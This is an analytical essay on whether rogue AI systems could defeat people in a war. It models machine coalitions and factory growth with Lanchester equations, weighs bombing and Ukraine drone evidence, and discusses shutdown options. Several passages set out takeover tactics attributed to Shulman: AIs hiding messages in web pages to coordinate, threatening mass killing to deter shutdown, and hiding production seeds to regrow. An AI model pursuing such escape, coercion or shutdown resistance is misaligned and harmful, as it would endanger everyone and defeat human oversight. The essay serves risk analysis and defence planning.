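Adding up all the world's machines makes sense only if they would fight on the same side. In 2026 their makers, owners and governments are rivals. An alliance of machines in China alone would be short of chips, and one in the United States alone would be short of robots.

Copies of a single model are the most likely to cooperate. Shulman told Patel that developers constantly start and stop copies during training, so the resulting goals may have little to do with whether any particular copy survives. One copy might therefore readily sacrifice itself for the rest. But one model's copies run on only part of the world's hardware. In 2025, three AI companies together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which would be 7 to 10 per cent each if they had shared it equally.

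Karnofsky's reply to the objection about rival owners assumes that AI systems would be willing to cooperate, and readers asked why they would be. Systems built for different purposes might have goals as varied as human ones, and if they pursue those goals single-mindedly, even a small difference might make them enemies. Karnofsky admitted he had no clear answer, but he thought that if developers trained all the systems in very similar ways, there was at least a reasonably high chance that they would share many goals or find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people.

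Systems trained in similar ways may well have similar faults, but they wouldn't necessarily be allies. Two systems that each try to control the same data centers, for example, would be rivals. They might still unite against people, as human factions often unite against a common enemy, and fight each other later. Shulman thinks they could easily communicate in secret by hiding messages in web pages or scientific papers. This would help them bargain, but it wouldn't give either a way to check whether the other would keep its promises.

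A machine that stays loyal to people counts twice, because the hostile side loses it and the human side gains it. If 60 million of 100 million machines turn against people and the rest stay loyal, the hostile side has 20 million more machines. If 10 million of those 60 million stay loyal instead, the two sides are equal.

People would benefit from such a split only if they could tell which machines were loyal. Otherwise, they might have to switch off all the machines, including those that ran their factories and defenses. Karnofsky expected that people in this position would get little use from their servers and robots, while the hostile machines kept using theirs.

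## Would growth during the war decide it?

Growth would decide a war only if the machines multiplied quickly compared with the rate at which the two sides destroyed each other. In a simple model where each fighter destroys one opponent a year, machines that double every year need to start with 71 per cent of the human side's strength to win, and machines that double every month need 12 per cent. If each fighter destroys one opponent a month, doubling every year hardly helps. People could cancel the advantage if they kept automated factories of their own.

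Real battles fit models of this kind badly. The percentages are useful for comparing one factor with another, but they are not forecasts.

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov in Russia each wrote down equations for how two armies wear each other down. Suppose that M machines fight H fighters on the human side, which can include machines that people still command. The attrition rate is the number of opponents that one fighter destroys per unit of time. Call it a for the human side's fighters and b for the machines. If every fighter can see an enemy and shoot at it, the forces shrink according to

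M′ = −aH
H′ = −bM

where M′ and H′ are the rates at which the two numbers change. As MacKay (2005) explains in *Lanchester combat models*, the quantity bM² − aH² then stays the same throughout the battle, because its rate of change is −2abMH + 2abMH, which is zero. If it is positive at the start, the machines can't run out first, so they win.

Under Lanchester's square law, a side's strength is its attrition rate multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because doubling a force doubles the shots it fires and halves the shots each member receives.

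In MacKay's example, a force is outnumbered two to one, but its fighters are three times as effective. If 100 such fighters meet 200 ordinary ones, the strengths are 3 × 100² = 30,000 and 200² = 40,000, so the larger force wins and has 100 fighters left.

Lanchester had another law, the linear law, for unaimed fire, such as artillery shelling a wood where the enemy is hiding. A larger force in the wood offers more targets, so it loses more. Strength is then proportional to numbers instead of their square.

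### Adding production

MacKay mentions that one can add growth to Lanchester's equations and still solve them with first-year undergraduate mathematics. The version below is an illustration, not a published finding. Let r be the growth rate of the machines and s the growth rate of the human side's forces:

M′ = rM − aH
H′ = sH − bM

A force with doubling time T grows at a rate of 0.693/T. The growth margin, g, is r − s.

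To see who wins, follow the ratio of machines to human-side fighters, x = M/H. It changes at the rate

x′ = bx² + gx − a

If x is small, the right-hand side is negative. The ratio falls, which makes the right-hand side more negative still, until no machines are left. If x is large, the ratio rises faster and faster until the human side has no fighters left. The machines win if they start above the value of x at which the right-hand side is zero:

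M0/H0 > 2a / (g + √(g² + 4ab))

M0 is the starting stock of machines and H0 is the human side's starting force. If g is zero, the right-hand side becomes √(a/b), so the machines win if bM0² is greater than aH0², which is the square law again.

The table gives the starting strength the machines need, as a fraction of the human side's, if the two sides are equally effective and the human side produces nothing.

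| Machines' doubling time | Each fighter destroys 1 opponent a year | Each fighter destroys 12 a year |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two years | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| One year | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Four months | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| One month | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| One week | 0.03 | 0.30 |

If the two sides are equally effective, only the growth margin divided by the attrition rate matters. For example, doubling every month when each fighter destroys 12 opponents a year gives the same answer as doubling every year when each destroys one.

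Suppose that 800,000 machines attack a million human-side fighters, and each fighter on either side destroys one opponent a year. Without production, the human side wins after 13 months with 600,000 fighters left. If the machines double every year, they win after 18 months with about 750,000 left. But if each fighter destroys 12 opponents a year, the human side wins in about five weeks whether or not the machines have factories, and loses only about 20,000 more fighters if they do.

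The stock each side starts with therefore almost entirely decides a short, fierce war. Two equal forces that produce nothing take about eight months to lose half their strength in the slower war and three weeks in the faster one. The battle of Iwo Jima lasted 36 days, so the right-hand column is closer to intense fighting. A war with long lulls between battles would be closer to the left-hand column.

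The model also shows that a tiny force could achieve little at realistic doubling times. With a doubling time of one year, 16,000 machines could defeat at most about 22,500 equally effective fighters, even in the slower war. With a doubling time of one week, they could defeat about 577,000.

### If people have factories too

The result depends only on the difference between the two growth rates, r − s. If both sides' forces double every month, the difference is zero and the machines need as many fighters as people have, just as they would if neither side produced anything. If the machines double every six months and the human side doubles every year, the machines need 0.71 of human strength in the slower war, the same as if they doubled every year against people with no factories.

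When growth is fast, growing slightly slower is a serious disadvantage. Suppose the machines double every month (30.4 days on average) and the human side doubles every 35 days. In the slower war, the machines then need about 0.6 of human strength. That is far better for people than the 0.12 in the table, but a difference of less than five days in doubling time still cuts the force the machines need by about two-fifths.

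Human births contribute almost nothing to s. Even if newborn children could fight, population growth of 1 per cent a year would raise the machines' requirement only from 0.71 to 0.72. The important questions are whether people control factories that can build more factories, and whether the AI running those factories stays loyal.

People wouldn't need better technology than the machines to match their growth rate. If people kept a tenth of an automated industry and it grew as fast as the machines' nine-tenths, the machines would still have nine times as much industry, but production would not increase that ratio.

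### A machine can't build and fight at once

So far, every machine has been able to fight and build at the same time. Suppose instead that each machine must do one or the other, and that the human side produces nothing. The machines do best if they all build while x is below r/b and all fight once x is above it. They can then win only if M0/H0 exceeds the smaller of a/r and √(a/b).

This makes slow growth useless. If the machines double their numbers in one year and each fighter destroys one opponent per year, a/r is 1.44 and √(a/b) is 1. The machines would do better to leave their factories and fight from the first day, so they need to match the full human strength instead of 0.71 of it. With a doubling time of four months, they need 0.48 of the human strength instead of 0.40, and with one month they still need 0.12.

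Building is worthwhile only if r is greater than √(ab). That requires doubling in less than about eight months in the slower war and in less than three weeks in the faster one. Three weeks is far quicker than any estimate based on existing factories.

The calculation assumes that enemies can reach the builders as easily as the fighters. Machines with factories far from the front could keep building while a smaller force delayed the enemy, so the safety of the factories matters as much as how fast they build.

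Fighters also need support. MacKay considers a force in which each fighting unit's effectiveness is proportional to the number of support units per fighting unit. Such a force is strongest when half its units are in support. Robots don't need food, but they do need power, repairs and ammunition, so a count of all the machines would overstate how many could fight.

### When output stops growing

Exponential growth might end during the war, for example because the machines run short of an imported chip. Suppose their factories can still make P machines a year but can't build more factories. Then M′ = P − aH. The factories replace the losses that P/a of the human side's fighters inflict, so the machines only have to be strong enough to defeat the rest.

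If people have a million fighters who each destroy one machine a year, factories making 200,000 machines a year replace what 200,000 of those fighters destroy, so the machines need to start with 800,000 instead of a million. If each fighter destroys 12 machines a year, the same factories replace what fewer than 17,000 fighters destroy. If production stops, the square law applies from that day on.

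A limit on the number of machines hurts them less than a limit on output, because machines with no room to expand could still use their factories to replace losses. In the slower war, a machine force with a doubling time of one month could stay at half the human side's original strength and still wear the human side down in about two years.

### How well do the laws fit real battles?

The square law has a poor record of matching real battles. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that Lanchester's equations had led to more than 700 theoretical developments, but that nobody had validated them for complex land battles. The best data come from two Second World War battles, the German–Soviet tank battle at Kursk in 1943 and the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944–45. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) found that neither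 the square law nor the linear law fitted the Ardennes. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that no law with constant attrition rates fitted either battle very well.

The square law fits Iwo Jima much better. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict each day's losses from earlier days. The paper scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than guessing the average daily loss every day. For American forces on Iwo Jima, R² was between 0.57 and 0.93, depending on how many earlier days were used. For both armies at Kursk it was always negative, and in one test of the German side it was almost −10. Iwo Jima is still weak support for the square law, because an earlier study cited in the paper found that the linear law also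 fitted that battle well, with an R² of 0.90.

MacKay isn't surprised by the poor fit. The model describes constant slaughter without tactics, and nobody keeps accurate daily records in such conditions. The good records that exist probably combine many small engagements. This is a reasonable defense of the mathematics, but a war across a whole planet would also consist of many separate engagements.

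Pincombe and colleagues found that each side's losses at Kursk varied with its own number of soldiers, a pattern called the log law. The side with more soldiers on a given day didn't inflict proportionally more losses. One proposed explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the result.

If the log law held in a war where forces could grow during the fighting, growth would matter more than it does under the square law. Each side would lose a fixed share of its force each year, so machines that reproduced faster than they were destroyed would keep increasing however many opponents they faced. The starting stock would affect only how long they took to win. But the log law can't be true for extreme numbers, since it implies that a single surviving soldier does as much damage as a million.

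Pincombe and colleagues also found that Soviet losses closely followed the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, with a correlation of 0.89. From the fourth day on, however, the amount the Germans fired was unrelated to how many soldiers they had. This suggests that doubling the number of robots in a machine army wouldn't double the damage they did unless supplies to the front doubled too.

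Fitting the laws separately to different phases of Kursk, such as attack and withdrawal, raised R² to about 0.8. But using the average losses in each phase worked equally well. Whether an army was attacking or retreating explained its losses better than the numbers on either side did.

### Concentration, timing and luck

In MacKay's example, the 100 better fighters lose to 200 ordinary ones, but they win if they can split the 200 into two groups and fight one group at a time. They have about 82 fighters left after the first battle and 58 after the second. If an army is split into N equal parts and the enemy fights them one after another, its strength is divided by N.

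Production has the same problem, because new machines arrive over time. A machine side that sent each week's output into battle would let the enemy fight it in small groups. It would usually do better to hold new machines back until it had a large force, if it could protect them while it waited.

A small force can also choose where to fight. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields*, asked how to divide an army among separate battlefields to destroy as many enemies as possible. Under the square law, the best plan sends each battlefield either nothing or exactly the force needed to wipe out the enemy there, with at most one exception. A side too weak to fight everywhere, whether machine or human, might therefore defeat its enemy one region at a time. The result assumes that a commander knows where the enemy is and can't move troops once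 the fighting starts.

Very large armies may get less from their numbers, because their members can't all reach a target at once. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) includes a family of models in which the square law holds for small forces but turns into the linear law as the forces become very large. A billion machines would be a trillion times as strong as a thousand equally effective ones under the square law, but only a million times as strong under the linear law.

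Luck also matters when the forces are near the dividing line. In *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, Liang and Zhong (2025) added chance to the square law, which made the predicted winner likely rather than certain to win. In their model, defenders who could bear losing half their force kept an advantage over attackers who could bear losing only 30 per cent of theirs, even in some cases where the square law favored the attackers. Machines that didn't break or surrender under heavy losses might have a similar advantage, which would not depend on production.

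### Quality in simulated drone battles

Under the square law, a force outnumbered two to one needs fighters four times as effective to draw. Quality can still matter more than growth. If each machine destroys four opponents a year and each human-side fighter destroys one, the machines can draw with half the human side's numbers, even if they build no more machines. If the machines were only as effective as the human-side fighters, they would have to double every five and a half months to draw from the same starting numbers.

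Numbers are similarly important in simulations of drone swarms. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated one swarm attacking a valuable target while another defended it. The number of defenders needed was proportional to the number of attackers multiplied by their relative rate of fire to the power of about 0.6. Doubling the number of attackers therefore doubled the number of defenders needed, while doubling the attackers' rate of fire raised it by about half. The square law predicts a power of 0.5 and the linear law 1, so the simulated swarms came fairly close to the square law.

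Tactics and range could outweigh both. In one simulated battle, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons. The attackers flew around the defenders, which didn't dodge, and destroyed all of them and the target. Giving the defenders weapons with too short a range had the same effect as making the attacking swarm 10 to 100 times larger, which is more than any realistic growth in a short war would offset.

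Clark and colleagues fitted a formula for how many defenders it takes to stop an attack. In one of their examples, stopping 50 attackers takes about 99 defenders with a high rate of fire, but only about 83 with half that rate and 50 per cent more range. A factory that made the first kind only slightly faster than it could make the second would therefore produce a weaker defence.

Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*. In their two more realistic models, the defence needed 52 and 65 defenders against 50 attackers with a 10 per cent longer range, but only 37 and 30 when the defenders had the longer range. The smaller reduction is 29 per cent, the same as the machines get from a one-year doubling time in the slower war.

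Their third model shows how easily a simulation can go wrong. Its attackers kept avoiding defenders they had almost certainly destroyed, and 21 defenders seemed to be enough whichever side had the longer range. Neither group of researchers tested its results against real drone battles.

### Have drone numbers decided battles in Ukraine?

The war in Ukraine is the best real test of mass-produced machines in combat, and having more drones hasn't decided the war. An officer in Ukraine's National Guard, interviewed for 24 Канал's *Более 4 тысяч FPV в месяц*, said that Russia had several times as many drones and that Ukraine had never had more. In some sectors, he said, the Russians launched more than 4,000 to 5,000 FPV drones a month. He said Ukraine relied on better drones and more skilled operators.

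Russia's larger numbers haven't brought it victory. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* attributed Ukraine's recent success to longer-range drones and to greater autonomy, which makes drones harder to jam. Fakti.bg's *Atlantic Council* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Mykola Beleskov, who found that Russia had captured much less territory in 2026 than in earlier periods and partly credited cheap interceptor drones. Ukrainian units say they shot down more than 400,000 Russian drones in roughly the first ten months of the year, but nobody has independently confirmed that figure.

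Buying more drones hasn't brought a matching rise in enemy losses either. According to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026), Ukraine's procurement agency ordered four times as many drones in 2026 as in 2025. Yet the number of Russian soldiers Ukraine says its drones killed or wounded stayed between about 26,000 and 34,000 a month, peaking in March. The comparison is rough because some of the drones may not have arrived and the order covers many types. It also lacks loss figures for 2025, so losses could have jumped at the start of 2026.

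One likely reason is that soldiers adapt. The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reports that the zone in which drones can kill anything that moves now extends up to 20 kilometers from the front, and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Drones caused about 70 per cent of the Russian losses that Ukraine reported for September, but once the enemy has hidden or spread out, additional drones find fewer targets.

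Neither side's output is a clean test of the growth margin, because both have been expanding production and copying each other's ideas. The model would predict a deadlock like this one if the margin were close to zero, but a deadlock would also be likely if drones made it easier to defend than to attack.

Most attack drones also differ from the machines in the model because they destroy themselves when they hit something, which makes them closer to ammunition than to soldiers. A larger supply lets the people who launch them destroy enemy fighters faster, but it does not add fighters. By the reasoning behind the table, a higher attrition rate on both sides makes wartime growth in the number of fighters less important.

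Two Ukrainian commanders have found a way to move the front, but only in some places. The Irish Times' *Can Ukraine break the deadlock at the front?* (2026) describes how their units cut Russian supply lines, destroy Russian drone teams, and then send in armored vehicles accompanied by drones. Ukraine says one such attack in August helped it retake about 80 square miles. The method depends on preparation and concentrating force, and analysts still think the war is more likely to end through talks than through a decisive military victory.

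A shortage of troops limits how widely Ukraine can use these tactics. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines already hold a growing part of Ukraine's front line. Machines that could also capture a village, search its houses and stay there would remove much of the need for infantry. A side that could mass-produce them might gain far more from its factories than either army in Ukraine has gained from drones.

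## Could people destroy the factories first?

People could probably stop a machine industry that was still small, or one that depended on a few chip plants and power stations. Destroying a large industry factory by factory would take far more destruction than Allied bombers achieved in Germany. Attacking fuel, electricity and transport would work better, but people need them too.

### How much destruction cancels growth

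Suppose that a machine industry would grow at a rate r if nobody attacked it, and that attacks destroy its capacity, C, at a rate k. Then

C′ = (r − k)C

and the industry grows only if r exceeds k. To cancel a doubling time of one year, attackers have to destroy half the stock each year. To cancel a doubling time of one month, they have to destroy half of it each month. If they destroy half each year and the industry would otherwise double every six months, it still doubles once a year.

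This assumes that attackers destroy a fixed share of the industry, however large it is. They are more likely to have a limited number of aircraft and missiles, which can destroy a fixed number K of factories a year. In that case C′ = rC − K, and the industry shrinks only if it starts with fewer than K/r factories.

Suppose that attackers can destroy 100 factories a year and the industry doubles every year. K/r is then about 144. If they attack when there are 100 factories, they destroy the last one after about 20 months. If they wait a year, there are 200, and after three years of attacks there are about 590. With a doubling time of one month, the same attackers could stop the industry from growing only if it had about 12 factories or fewer.

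Waiting does less harm if people can expand their own forces. If the number of factories they could destroy also doubled every year, starting at 100, they would eliminate an industry of 200 factories in two years.

### Where each side is fragile

A machine industry's obvious weak points are its few chip plants, its large data centers and its electricity supply.

The best historical evidence about electricity comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff inspected German plants and questioned most of the country's surviving leaders. They calculated that destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of Germany's generating capacity, and destroying 95 would have removed more than half. The Allies never made the grid a main target, partly because they thought Germany could replace lost power in one region with power from others. The Survey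 concluded that Germany could not have done this, and that German officials had feared the Allies would find out.

People rely on the same grid for water, heating and refrigeration. They also can't wait as long for repairs, because a robot can stand idle without power for months, longer than a person can live without food. In Germany, the plants that made synthetic fuel also made much of the nitrogen for explosives and fertilizer. After bombers hit the plants, planners cut farmers' share of the nitrogen from 54 per cent in the 1943–44 crop year to nothing in the next. A few weeks before the surrender, the production minister, Albert Speer, gave farmers some nitrogen again because he thought the war was lost and wanted to save the next harvest.

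*War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) reports that the death rate in Bavarian towns rose from 122 to 191 per 10,000 people in 1944, but only from 127 to 145 in the countryside. Bombs presumably caused some of the difference, but town dwellers also had worse food.

Britain coped much better. By 1942 it was importing food at half the rate of the war's first nine months, yet people ate about as many calories as before, because farmers plowed up grassland and people ate more bread and potatoes. But those farmers had fuel and a growing supply of tractors, which farmers might lack in a war that wrecked the grid.

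### What bombing did to German production

German war production roughly tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944, despite Allied bombing. Harrison and Voth warn that the official index overstated Speer's success, but they think much of the growth was real. According to the Survey, the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the Allies had seriously attacked the plants. In the last week of February 1944, bombers dropped 3,636 tons on aircraft factories, yet deliveries were still higher in March than in January.

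Much of German industry had been working only one shift a day, so managers could make use of idle machines. The bombs also damaged buildings more than the machine tools inside them, and officials moved production into many small workshops. A machine industry that already ran day and night would have no idle shifts, but it could pause building new factories to repair damaged ones.

Harrison and Voth estimate that the Second World War destroyed about a sixth of the industrial capital in what became the British and American zones of Germany. Even so, West Germany had 20 per cent more industrial capital in 1945 than in 1936. If attackers destroyed a sixth of a machine industry every year, its doubling time would lengthen from one year to only about 16 months. Modern weapons would do more damage because they are more accurate. Only about 20 per cent of the bombs that the Allies aimed at precise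 targets fell within 1,000 feet of them.

Attacks on fuel did far more harm than attacks on aircraft plants. Output from German synthetic fuel plants fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks of May 1944 to 17,000 tons in September. Fighter deliveries peaked that month at 3,375, but only a minority of the planes appeared in combat. The Survey couldn't establish what had happened to the rest, though it suspected that some lacked fuel or pilots. In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks at the Vistula to stop the Soviet army, but the tanks had no gasoline and the Soviets overran them. Robots wouldn't need years of pilot training, but they too would need power to fight.

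Shutting a fuel plant was much easier than keeping it shut. Several thousand workers got Leuna, the largest plant, partly running again about ten days after the first raid. The Allies attacked it 22 times, dropping 18,328 tons of bombs, to hold its average output to 9 per cent of capacity. If robots could repair such a plant in half the time, attackers would have to return about twice as often.

The attack on transport finally brought down the whole German economy. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in mid-August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. British investigators compared 31 railway districts and found that the 23 under attack accounted for the entire decline. War production fell a month or two after rail traffic did.

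Harrison and Voth offer this rough picture of how the damage grew:

| Period | Bombs on economic targets per quarter | Share aimed at transport | War production lost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until spring 1943 | 7,000 tons | 14% | none |
| Spring 1943 to summer 1944 | 81,000 tons | 33% | 16 index points |
| From summer 1944 | 285,000 tons | 40% | 123 index points |

Between the last two periods, bomb tonnage rose 3.5-fold and losses rose nearly eightfold. Harrison and Voth think civilians had absorbed the earlier losses by going without goods and services, until they had little left to give up. Germany was also losing on every front by then, so bombing alone didn't cause the collapse.

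The raids on ball-bearing factories show that a part every industry needs can still be a poor target. About half of Germany's bearings came from around one town, Schweinfurt. After a raid in August 1943, output there in September was 35 per cent of its earlier level. During a raid in October, German defenses shot down 62 of 228 bombers, and the Allies did not attack the town again for four months. In that time the Germans used up stocks, redesigned equipment to use other bearings and spread out production. The Survey found that the raids had no measurable effect on essential war production.

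Fuel and rail transport were better targets because Germany had small reserves of fuel and no good replacement for its railways. Electricity looks like a similar target in a machine industry, since storing months of it would take an enormous number of batteries. Chip plants are a less certain target. Chips are small enough to stockpile, and existing robots would keep working, so destroying the plants might not affect the fighting for a year or more.

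Attacks can also slow growth by making the enemy move its factories. In the year to November 1944, Germany relocated 4,100 factories, which took more than 70 per cent of its available construction materials. If a machine industry spent 70 per cent of its building effort on moving factories, a one-year doubling time would become 3.3 years, even if attackers destroyed nothing. The scattered German plants also depended more on the railways, so later attacks on transport did more damage.

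All these attacks required control of the air. The Allies lost more than 40,000 aircraft, including those damaged beyond repair, and almost 160,000 airmen. If machines could defend their own airspace, people might never be able to attack the same targets as often as the Allies attacked Leuna.

### Drone factories in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine's drone industry has also grown under attack. *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (Meduza, 2026) reports that Ukraine expects to make about 7 million drones in 2026, up from about 2 million in 2024, a doubling time of 13 months. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries to the army were almost 3.7 times those of 2025. Despite the headline, production may have grown less than deliveries, because the ministry could also be buying a larger share of what factories make.

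Russia hadn't managed to reduce Ukraine's drone production significantly by July, according to Expansión's *Ucrania convierte los drones en una industria que redefine su guerra* (2026). Experts quoted in UNIAN's *Росія та Україна тепер знищують дрони один одного ще на етапі виробництва* (2026) expect strikes on drone factories to cause temporary shortages in both countries but not to decide the war. Both countries have many production sites, repair them quickly and get components from abroad. But even a short interruption can reduce attacks, because the armies often use drones almost as soon as they leave the factory.

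The strikes have still made expansion harder. Meduza reports that Ukrainian property owners don't want to rent to drone makers because the buildings could become targets. Some firms have opened plants or headquarters in Estonia and the United States, where they can expand safely. Ukraine's workshops also have foreign suppliers and foreign money. A machine industry at war with every country would have none of these advantages, so Ukraine's experience probably overstates how well scattered machine factories would survive.

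Russia's drone industry is much more concentrated, but it has kept expanding. Russia assembles many of its long-range attack drones in the Alabuga industrial zone, 1,300 kilometers from Ukraine. Sutea argues in *Shahed is evolving threat that will keep haunting Ukraine* that these drones improved so quickly because their factories faced no serious, sustained threat. Russia launched more than 54,000 of these drones and their decoys in 2025.

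Ukraine struck the Alabuga drone plant several times in April and early May 2026, according to Forbes' *Kako sada Rusija i Ukrajina uništavaju dronove*. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) reports that by September Russia had added five production halls there and was still using Chinese parts. Russia is also preparing 42,000 square meters of underground space for the drone industry, according to the Institute for the Study of War's analysis in Focus' *Перемещают БпЛА под землю* (2026). A few strikes are evidently not enough to stop a large plant, even when its location is known.

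Putting a factory underground protects its machinery but not its supplies. Germany put only a small part of its war production underground, and disrupted transport often stopped those plants too. Ukraine has begun to attack Russian suppliers as well as assembly plants. In May 2026 it hit a factory that makes navigation equipment for several types of drone and for guided bombs. Forbes points out that Ukraine's existing jammers would be more effective if Russia had fewer of these devices. That could help Ukraine more than destroying one assembly hall, but only if Russia can't quickly make or buy the equipment elsewhere.

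Data centers are harder to scatter than drone workshops. According to the Kyiv Independent, Powers' newspaper, a third data center belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex shut down after a reported drone attack.

### Threats that could protect the machines

People would have the best chance of stopping the machines early on, while the machines still depended on a few data centers and had no industry of their own. Shulman's suggestion that an AI could protect the data centers by threatening mass killing applies to this period. He told Patel that governments would have to treat an AI with a weapon capable of mass killing more like a nuclear power than like a criminal.

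Patel objected that a government should prefer losing most of its population to losing everything. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be kept. The machines would ask only that nobody interfere while they built robots and factories that could survive without people. Shulman didn't think the threat alone would give them control of the world, but he thought it could deter many countermeasures.

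Suppose that leaders see a 50 per cent chance that the machines would carry out the threat if attacked, and that it would kill 80 per cent of people. If an attack on the data centers were certain to stop the machines, it would kill 40 per cent of people on average. Waiting would kill more people on average if it carried more than a 40 per cent chance that the machines later killed everyone. Leaders who cared about future generations should attack at lower odds, because survivors of the threatened disaster could rebuild. But leaders may put more weight on their own survival, and they could only guess at all these numbers.

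The threat is less believable while people still run the power stations, because carrying it out could cut off the machines' own electricity. Governments might still be afraid to test it, as they are with nuclear threats. If they agreed to leave the machines alone, the machines could become less dependent on people, which would make the threat more believable every year.

Cheaper production could also weaken any threat people made in return. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, considers two rival states, one with much better AI. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the attacker can afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cuts the cost of stopping one to $100,000, the defender gains the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without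 progress in robotics. A machine side with its own factories might gain the same advantage over people's missiles, so even before its industry was especially large, people could lose the ability to destroy it.

### Production seeds

The machines could survive the loss of human workers and almost all their own industry if they had a production seed, Shulman's concept of the minimum equipment needed to regrow an industrial base.

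Shulman told Patel that mutual destruction would be a much weaker deterrent against self-reproducing machines. If the machines cared little about losing individual copies, they could put seeds in remote places, destroy as much of everything else as possible, and then regrow.

The machines would also be safer with several seeds than with one. If people had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of ten seeds, at least one would survive about 65 per cent of the time.

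Shulman's main caveat is that a seed built with present technology would have to be very large. A seed that large would be hard to hide and would need a lot of power, so it would share many of the weaknesses of the industry it was supposed to replace. For now, this is a strong reason to doubt that machines could survive a war that destroyed the world economy.

Even a working seed would take time to regrow. If it had to become ten million times larger and doubled in size every year, it would need about 23 years, and after five years it would be only 32 times its original size. Human survivors could use that time to look for it. A small group of people with crop seeds, animals and hand tools can feed itself and have children without modern industry. But their numbers would grow far more slowly than the machines', so they would have to find the seed while it was small.

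### Would people act in time?

The growth condition favors an early attack, but people have to know there is something to attack. If they were unknowingly building factories for hostile AI, as in Shulman's simplest scenario, they could lose years before they realized they were in a conflict.

Even an open attack might be hard to recognize. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organization RAND in which officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts systems around the world. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible and have begun to take over factories.

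Before they knew this, the players couldn't agree on whom to fight. They wanted to prepare for a wider war with China if it was responsible, but wanted its help in shutting down networks if the cause was rogue AI. They thought doing both would be very hard.

A week's delay matters little if only the factories are growing, because factories that double every year would expand by only 1.3 per cent in that time. But software can spread much faster than factories, and a war with the wrong country could use up the missiles and aircraft that people would need against the machines.

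Even when the players knew the culprit, they doubted that the United States could shut down the affected systems on a large scale, and they didn't know which to disconnect first or what else would fail as a result. Many of the systems belong to private companies, some of them foreign. The players also found that the government had no plan ready. The exercises each lasted two hours and assumed that the AI had already spread around the world, so they are better evidence of poor preparation than of what prepared governments could do.

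More drastic measures would put even more people at risk. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three: disabling electronics over wide areas, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialized AI to fight the rogue AI. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of them reliable and warned of catastrophic damage to everyone else.

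Governments could reduce the harm from a shutdown by preparing for it in peacetime. Players in the RAND exercises wanted secure communications, backup systems for essential services, and ways to switch off particular machines instead of whole networks. A country that could keep supplying water and food without the main grid could justify cutting the power much earlier, on weaker evidence, while the machine industry was still small enough to destroy.

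## Would fast production push either side to strike first, and could agreed limits prevent it?

Fast production would give both sides a reason to strike first. People might attack because they expected to be too weak to win later, and machines might attack because they expected people to think this way. Agreed limits could remove much of the danger if they prevented sudden shifts in power and people noticed any breach in time to respond. A cap of 1 million robots would give people more than seven years of warning if the machines doubled every year, but only about seven months if they doubled every month.

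### The cost of starting late

Gubrud's 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, considers rival states whose factories can copy themselves. He imagined molecular machines that replicate in as little as 15 minutes, which might let a country turn all its available materials and energy into weapons within about a day. A rival that started one copying cycle late would have half as many weapons until resources ran short. Gubrud thought a lead of a few to one might be enough to guarantee that a surprise attack succeeded. Each country would therefore want to start building first.

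He also expected this arms race to create pressure to attack. As the weapons multiplied, opposing machines would crowd the oceans and the space around the Earth, bringing each closer to its nearest enemy. A side that attacked everywhere at once could do enormous damage before the other side's signals to fight back could arrive. Unequal rivals would have further reasons to act early. A country with slower factories might start building in secret, and an established power might attack a newcomer that was catching up.

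The 15-minute generations and the oceans full of tiny weapons depend on molecular manufacturing. But Gubrud pointed out that any fully automated arms industry could replicate itself, though more slowly. During the Cold War, the need for human workers limited arms production, because people get tired, make mistakes and resist senseless wars. An automated industry could start on leaders' orders without delay or resistance.

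A short delay matters much less with the slower cycle. If machines double every 15 minutes, a country that starts an hour late faces a force 16 times the size of its own. If they take a year to double, starting a month late leaves the rival only 6 per cent larger, and it takes a full year's delay for the rival to be twice as large. Leaders would have time to check whether a reported build-up was real, though they couldn't safely ignore it for several years.

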